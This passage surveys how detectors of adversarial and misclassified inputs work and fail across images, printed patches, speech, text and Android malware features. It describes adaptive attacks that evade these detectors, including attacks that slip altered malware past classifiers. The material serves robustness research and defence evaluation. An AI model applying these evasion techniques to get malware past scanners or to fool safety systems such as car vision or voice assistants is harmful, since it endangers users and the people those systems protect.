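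One measurement suggests that photographs from ImageNet-A look unusual inside a network, at least as a group. Hendrycks and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of one network's representations of two sets of images. The distance was about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set, and about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. Part of the gap may come from the mix of classes, since ImageNet-A covers only 200 of them. A difference between two sets also doesn't mean that each photograph is unusual. A test on whole batches, such as USAD, would be better suited to detecting such a difference than a test on single images.

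In a one-per-class ensemble, a nail detector would train on dragonflies altered to pass for nails, but its training set would include an unaltered dragonfly on a wooden board only by chance. Two experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that training on either altered images or hard photographs would not help much, although both experiments concern classifiers. Adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. When they trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the other 20% was still below 2%. Hard photographs apparently have little in common that a network of this kind can learn from a few thousand examples, so a detector trained on some of them might not recognise others.

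These ensembles might do better on unaltered photographs, because the detectors that Yin and colleagues trained seem to respond to the object itself. A nail detector, for example, might reject a picture of wood with no nail in it. Testing this properly would require many more ImageNet detectors than the one they built.

### Catching both kinds of error with a mirror image

In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) give the strongest evidence that one test can catch both attacks and natural mistakes. They noticed that mirroring a photograph usually leaves a classifier's probabilities about the same if the classifier labelled it correctly, but often changes them if the label was wrong.

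Their score measures the difference between the two lists of probabilities. If p is the list for the original image and q is the list for the mirrored one, the score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p, q) = sum over classes i of p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose a classifier gives an image 90% for frog and 10% for truck. If it gives the mirrored copy 85% and 15%, the score, which measures how much the two outputs differ, is 0.01. If it gives the copy 30% and 70%, the score is 0.79. The system refuses the image when the score is above a threshold. This method needs only one extra pass through the network and no retraining. Zooming in by 5% or adjusting the brightness curve instead of mirroring the image gives similar results.

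Against Carlini-Wagner attacks that ignored the detector and aimed for any wrong label, mirroring gave an AUC of 93.6% and 97.6% on two CIFAR-10 networks and 96.6% on ImageNet. Natural errors were harder. These are the AUCs for telling ordinary mistakes from correct labels:

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own confidence | 80.6% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| Stability score | 81.4% | 83.5% | 85.2% |
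| Small network trained to predict mistakes | 84.6% | 86.4% | 87.5% |

The stability score therefore detects natural mistakes, but barely better than the classifier's confidence does. On two classifiers with some adversarial training, it did slightly worse.

The best results come from a separate network that takes the logits of the image and of five transformed copies. For ImageNet, it uses only the logits of the 20 classes that ranked highest on the original image, which gives 120 numbers. It learns from examples which patterns in these numbers accompany mistakes. Bahat and colleagues recommend the network only for natural errors, because an attacker could exploit its greater complexity. They considered running the stability test first and the network second, but warn that an attacker might then fool the network into rejecting images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

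Bahat and colleagues also attacked the stability test with full knowledge of how it works, aiming for a wrong label chosen in advance. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack got past the mirror test every time, changing each pixel by an average of 1.6 brightness levels out of 255. They then lowered the softmax temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. With T at 0.12, the attack succeeded only 53% of the time, and the pixels in the successful images changed by an average of 7.5 levels, which people could see.

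They explain that a low temperature makes the attacker's task harder because the score then depends on the few leading classes. Another explanation is that a low temperature hides the gradient by pushing the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. For example, logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck give cat 72% at a temperature of 1, but more than 99.9% at 0.12. The search may therefore have missed images that would have worked. When any wrong label would do, the attack succeeded with changes that were not easy to see. The test's resistance to attackers is therefore in doubt, but this doesn't affect its results on natural errors, where no one is searching for a way past the detector.

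It is less clear whether the test would work on ImageNet-A. The natural errors that Bahat and colleagues studied were a classifier's ordinary mistakes on test images, and many were probably close calls between similar classes. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoided such close calls. They also used ten crops of each photograph (by convention, the four corners and the centre, with a mirror image of each), which removed every photograph that the ResNet-50 networks would have labelled correctly after a shift or a flip.

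The stability test works even if the label stays wrong, as long as the probabilities change. The alligator might well trigger it, since the predicted class varied erratically from one video frame to the next. In another example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a network confidently labelled a picture "banana", and changing the colours corrected the label. The test would miss a photograph that the network labels "nail" in every crop and colour.

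### Refusing photographs that the classifier got right

A detector can also fail by refusing an unusual photograph that the classifier labelled correctly. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) explains how this happens when a detector relies on confidence. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are fairly distinct, but many ImageNet classes look alike, so a large classifier often divides its probability among several of them. If the logits are 12 for Norwich terrier, 11.8 for Norfolk terrier and about 0 for everything else, the probabilities are roughly 55% and 45%. A detector that requires 60% confidence would refuse the picture, even though it shows a known class and the label may be right.

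Tests that look for unusual activations have a related problem, because a classifier can label an unusual photograph correctly. A detector that refused every photograph like those in ImageNet-A would block about 978 wrong labels and 22 right ones per 1,000 photographs if it were attached to the original ResNet-50, but 74 wrong labels and 926 right ones if it were attached to the largest Perception Encoder model. The photographs would be just as unlike the standard ImageNet pictures in both cases, so a detector that measures only this difference would do much more harm as the classifier improved.

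The drawbacks of refusing an input depend on what happens next. Basart suggests that a robot could hand control to a human operator when it encounters something unfamiliar, and that a medical system could send a strange scan to a doctor. Unnecessary refusals then take up people's time, and the system refuses most often on rare cases, including those it could have handled.

A detector trained to predict the classifier's mistakes, like the small network of Bahat and colleagues, is better suited to this problem because it learns to tell right labels from wrong ones instead of normal images from unusual ones. But it learns from one classifier's mistakes, and a better classifier makes different ones, so an operator would probably have to retrain it whenever the classifier changes.

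Basart recommends a simpler remedy for similar classes: using the largest logit instead of the largest probability. The terrier's logit of 12 is high whether or not another breed scores 11.8, so the detector would accept the photograph. In Basart's large-scale tests, the largest logit was better than confidence at recognising unknown classes. It doesn't help on ImageNet-O, probably because a *Tyrannosaurus* that a network confidently labels "triceratops" can have as high a logit for that class as a real triceratops.

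## Patches, moved images, sound and program files

Research on detectors mostly assumes an attacker who makes small digital changes to a photograph of one centred object, a classifier with a fixed list of classes, and a user who can accept a refusal. Many real uses break at least one of these assumptions. A printed sticker is a large change, a speech recogniser can output any sentence, changes to a malicious program don't have to preserve how it looks, and a self-driving car must keep steering even when its detector rejects an image.

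### Printed patches

A patch attack replaces one region of a picture with a pattern the attacker chooses. The pattern can have any colours and needn't be hard to see, since passers-by may take it for decoration on a T-shirt. The attacker can print the pattern instead of editing the image file.

Much of the recent work concerns object-detection networks, which find and label objects in a scene, such as pedestrians. The defences look for the patch and usually blank it out instead of rejecting the image. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences using 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 images. They mainly measured average precision, a score out of 100 for how completely and accurately a network finds people. Patches designed to hide people reduced the average score across 11 networks to 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised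 it to 77, and two others, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to 76. NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image, but PAD took about 30 seconds, which is too slow for a moving camera.

Patches that look like ordinary pictures were harder to find. For one standard attack, the area NAPGuard marked had a 77% overlap with the real patch, but for one natural-looking attack the overlap was 11%. Natural-looking patches also did much less harm. With no defence, the networks scored 71 to 73 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three other attacks.

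Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and standard patches, although earlier researchers had thought that natural-looking patches evade defences because their fine detail blends in with the surroundings. The standard patches were statistically similar to one another, while the natural-looking ones were less alike, which suggests that the defences had learned what the standard patches look like. Retraining on a more varied collection helped unevenly. Against a kind of patch missing from the new training set, it raised the score of one defence, SAC, from 4 to 71, but that of another, Adyolo, only from 18 to 22. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still names a lack of patch collections as a serious limit on the development of defences.

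*IAP* (2025) describes an attack on image classifiers that chooses the position and pattern of a patch so that people hardly notice it. The researchers first made the altered images against the classifier, then passed them through six patch defences. The attack had a high success rate against all six, including 100% against SAC, where no other attack in the comparison exceeded 11.6%.

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which easily got past SAC but hardly affected PAD. They attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation network, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. That is a weak reason for confidence, because attackers have often found ways round missing gradients in other defences. Zheng and colleagues give a better reason for the resistance of Zmask and Jedi, which is that an attacker who suppresses the signs these defences look for also weakens the patch. Zmask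 looks for unusually strong activations, and Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, meaning unpredictable pixel values. Even so, Jedi was among the six defences that the attack in *IAP* got past.

Many patch detectors also rely on a fixed threshold, such as how much entropy is too much, and an attacker who knows the value can stay just below it. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, use a whole range of thresholds instead. They add up the activations at each position in the network's first convolutional layer to get a map M. For each threshold β between 0 and 1, they mark the positions where

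M_ij ≥ β · max(M)

If the strongest activation is 10, a β of 0.3 marks every position with a value of 3 or more, and a β of 0.8 marks only those with 8 or more. A patch tends to produce dense clumps of marks. For each β, SpaNN records the number of marks, the number of clumps, and the mean and spread of the distances within clumps. A small network then uses how these four numbers change as β rises to decide whether the image contains a patch. The method doesn't assume there is only one patch. Its accuracy was at least 86.1% for object-detection networks and 96.6% for image classifiers, whatever the number of patches. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many patches it would catch at a low false positive rate.

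Zheng and colleagues found that defences which had worked on digital patches generally worked on printed ones too, although PAD did much worse. They photographed 30 kinds of printed patch in different light, from different angles and at up to nine metres. The patches became less effective with distance.

### Moved, dimmed and dirty pictures

The usual norms are a poor guide to how visible a movement is. If a CIFAR-10-sized image has black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L2 distance is √3,072, or about 55, the largest possible, but a person sees the same stripes.

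An attacker who can only rotate and shift an image chooses an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Angles from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps, combined with whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, give 2,989 versions, so the attacker can try them all. These three choices leave very little freedom to copy another image's hidden-layer representation, which may help detectors that measure distance. But people often take tilted photographs, and a detector that rejected them all would be a nuisance.

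There is little evidence on how well detectors catch images that have been shifted or rotated. Aldahdooh and colleagues found a 58% average for NIC on CIFAR-10, but that figure combines an attack that shifts and rotates images with three other attacks. The main adaptive attacks on the four families of detector all altered pixel values rather than moving the image.

Ma and colleagues tested NIC on three other kinds of large change. One makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, one covers part of the picture with a small rectangle, and one imitates dirt on a lens. NIC detected 100% of the altered images on three MNIST networks and three ImageNet networks, though on ImageNet it also flagged about one in seven normal pictures. Other detectors were much less consistent. On ImageNet pictures with altered brightness, feature squeezing caught 40%, a denoiser caught 69% and the detector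 based on local intrinsic dimensionality caught 89%.

These results show that a detector fitted only to normal images can catch changes far outside the usual limits. But the altered images came from DeepXplore, a network-testing tool that searches for inputs that activate neurons ordinary inputs leave inactive. Because NIC looks for unusual activations, these images were very nearly what it is designed to detect. A dim photograph that fools the classifier through its usual neurons would be a harder test. The attacks also were not designed to evade NIC, and the adaptive attack that Ma and colleagues ran measured change only by L2 distance. These experiments therefore don't show how NIC would handle an attacker who chose the lighting or the dirt to evade it.

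### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser turns a recording into a string of letters instead of choosing from a list of classes. An attack that aims only to cause an error achieves little, because the result is typically a misspelling. Attackers therefore choose a target phrase and alter the recording until the recogniser outputs it.

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) proposes a detector that transcribes both the full recording and its opening part, usually the first half. In normal speech, the transcript of the opening part should match the beginning of the full transcript. An attack tunes its changes to the whole recording, and *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) explains that this distorts how each part of the sequence depends on the others.

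Suppose someone says "play some quiet music" and an attacker alters the recording so that the recogniser outputs "unlock the back door". If the first half alone still produces "play some", it doesn't match "unlock the", the start of the full transcript, and the detector flags the recording. One version of the score counts the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one transcript into the other, ignoring spaces.

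The designers reported that their detector resisted adaptive attacks that had defeated four simpler methods based on transforming the sound. Tramèr and colleagues included it among the thirteen defences they studied because it was the only defence not focused on images that they had seen at three leading conferences. They thought the designers' main attack looked almost right, but that its success rate was suspiciously low for an attack that could change the recording without limit.

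Tramèr and colleagues used gradient descent to minimise

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_pre), t_pre)

Here x′ is the altered recording, f is the recogniser, t is the target phrase, x′_pre is the first part of the recording and t_pre is the beginning of the target phrase. The loss L is low when the transcript matches the phrase. Taking t_pre from the target phrase rather than the current transcript keeps the two terms from conflicting. If the recogniser currently outputs "play the back door", a t_pre taken from that transcript would push the first part towards "play the" while the other term pushed it towards "unlock the".

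The designers had also tried cutting the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length. Tramèr and colleagues made the attack work for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, and found that it also worked for cuts in between. The attack produced the target phrase and passed the detector every time. Evading the detector raised the median size of the largest change to any sound value from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels. They suspected a mistake in the designers' own attack but couldn't confirm it, because the designers had not released its code.

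The failure resembles that of the noise test on images. Ordinary attacks left an inconsistency because their objective did not penalize it, and an attacker could remove it by adding one term to the objective. *WaveGuard* (2021) acknowledges that the temporal-dependency check is ineffective. It also notes that the high detection rates reported for an earlier detector, which used audio compression and filtering, were not tested against adaptive attacks.

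### Word changes and a detector that crosses over

A faint change to an image has no obvious equivalent in text. Replacing "gripping" with "tedious" in a film review alters one word and reverses its meaning, while replacing ten actors' names may not change the reviewer's verdict. An attacker has to keep the meaning, and the number of altered words is a poor measure of whether it has been kept.

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, tested Dense-Layer-Analysis on text and sound as well as images. For text, they attacked a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, replacing words without changing the length of the review. For sound, they attacked the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, using recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection. They gave the detector a layer that reads sequences in order, because recordings produce activation sequences of different lengths.

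They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. The scores were 0.960 for text and 0.820 for sound. On a test with equal numbers of normal and attacked recordings, flagging every recording would score 0.667. A detector would score 0.820 on the same test if it caught 82% of attacks and flagged 18% of normal recordings, and few people would want a voice assistant that refused that many normal requests.

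The text result looks better, but both results come from tests using attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Sperl and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their image detector later failed against a better attack.

### Program files and yes-or-no features

A person can't judge whether two program files look alike, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Changing one byte may stop a program from running, while adding a large block of unused code may leave its behaviour unchanged. An attacker mainly needs the altered program to run and still do its harm.

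Many malware classifiers for Android phones reduce an app to a list of features with the value 1 or 0, such as whether it asks for permission to send text messages. Changing four features gives an L0 distance of 4, an L2 distance of 2 and an L-infinity distance of 1, and the L-infinity distance stays at 1 however many features change. No feature can change slightly, so attacks are naturally sparse and the number of changed features is a suitable measure of their size.

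Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attacked classifiers that use 10,000 such features. Gradient attacks produce fractions, such as 0.3 of a permission, and rounding them can ruin the attack. Against an undefended network, a Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded at most 49% of the time with older ways of rounding. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead rounded the largest changes first, one at a time, and stopped as soon as the classifier accepted the app as harmless. The same attack then succeeded every time. Their own attack also uses a smooth substitute for the number of changed features,

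sum over features i of δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

where δ_i is the change to feature i and σ is a small constant. With σ at 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, or almost one whole feature, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09.

They ran this attack on 3,104 malicious apps. The table gives the share that passed as harmless. In the second column, the attacker ignored the detector, and the system blocked every app the detector flagged. In the last three columns, the attacker took any detector into account.

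| Defence | Detector ignored | Up to 10 features changed | No limit | Median features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Kernel density | 91.8% | 93.1% | 100% | 4 |
| Dense-Layer-Analysis | 94.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 4 |
| Extra class for attacked apps | 61.4% | 97.5% | 100% | 4 |
| Separate network reading the features | 97.9% | 94.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Adversarial training on several attacks | – | 23.3% | 96.6% | 30 |
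| PAD-SMA | 3.3% | 36.3% | 94.6% | 13 |

The first four detectors added almost nothing against an attacker who knew about them, and three of the four helped little even against one who didn't. Kernel density flagged 8.3% of the apps altered by an attacker who didn't know about it, compared with 3.7% of ordinary test apps. The separate network did worse than chance, flagging 2.1% of attacked apps and 5.1% of ordinary ones.

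PAD-SMA, which is unrelated to the patch defence PAD, trains both its classifier and its detector against a mixture of attacks. In its designers' tests, 15 attacks with no limit on changes had succeeded less than 17% of the time, while the new attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. Adversarial training was the only part of the defence that made the attacker change many more features. *REPLICANT* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as one of the few defences that have consistently shown robustness in tests.

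These success rates are for altered lists of features, not working apps. Finding a working program that matches an altered list is called the inverse-mapping problem, and some lists may have no such program. Attackers can avoid the problem by changing the program itself, for instance by transplanting code from harmless apps, as *REPLICANT* describes. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found that retraining a classifier on altered feature lists did not protect it well against changes to real programs. Retraining on changed programs did help against such attacks on Android.

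Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not evaluate the noise test, NIC or the one-per-class ensembles. Ma and colleagues tested NIC only on image networks, and Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors only on images. Finding out how these detectors perform on sound, text and program files would take new experiments.

### When a refusal does the damage

Laidlaw (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, starts from the assumption that in many safety-critical uses it costs less to abstain than to give a wrong answer. *ATRO* (2020) makes the cost explicit for problems with two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the average cost is

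share of inputs accepted with a wrong label + c · share of inputs refused

Suppose a classifier mislabels 80 of 1,000 inputs, and with a detector it refuses 100 and mislabels 30. Each error counts as a loss of 1 and each refusal as a loss of c. If c is 0.2, the detector lowers the average loss from 0.08 to 0.05. If c is 0.5, the average loss is 0.08 with or without the detector. When c is 0, a system can refuse every input with no loss. When c is at least 0.5, refusing is never better than guessing between two classes, because such a guess is wrong no more than half the time.

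For a car, c depends on what the car does next. Slowing down in an empty street may do little harm, but braking hard on a motorway could be as dangerous as the mistake it was meant to prevent. If the detector removes the suspicious region instead of refusing the whole picture, a false alarm can remove a pedestrian from the car's view. In the tests with printed patches, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD often mistook people for patches.

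A malware scanner can set a flagged app aside for further analysis or treat it as malicious. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compared the two approaches. With the separate network as detector, the system wrongly called 3.2% of harmless apps malicious when it set flagged apps aside, and 10.6% when it treated them as malicious. The 3.2% leaves out the 5.1% of apps that somebody still had to examine.

An attacker may also want the system to refuse. Someone could put a printed pattern beside a road to make cars stop, or alter a competitor's app so that an app store's scanner blocks it. Common measures of robustness miss these attacks because they don't count refusing an altered input as an error. Under the measure in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021), a system would get a perfect score even if an attacker made it refuse every altered input. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness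 with Rejection* proposes penalties for refusal that can account for such attacks.

Causing a refusal is often easier than causing an accepted error, because the attacker only has to trigger the detector. Suppose a rule refuses any image that has a different label within 1.4 levels. If the nearest wrong label is 6 levels away, a change of 4.6 levels is enough to cause a refusal, which is less than the 6 needed to change the label. Ensembles with one detector per class may also be vulnerable to forced refusals, because each detector never trains on altered images from its own class.

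Sperl and colleagues propose that an alarm from Dense-Layer-Analysis should call in a human expert, but an attacker could overload the experts with alarms without fooling the classifier. If each check takes 30 seconds, 1,000 alarms an hour would keep more than eight experts fully occupied.
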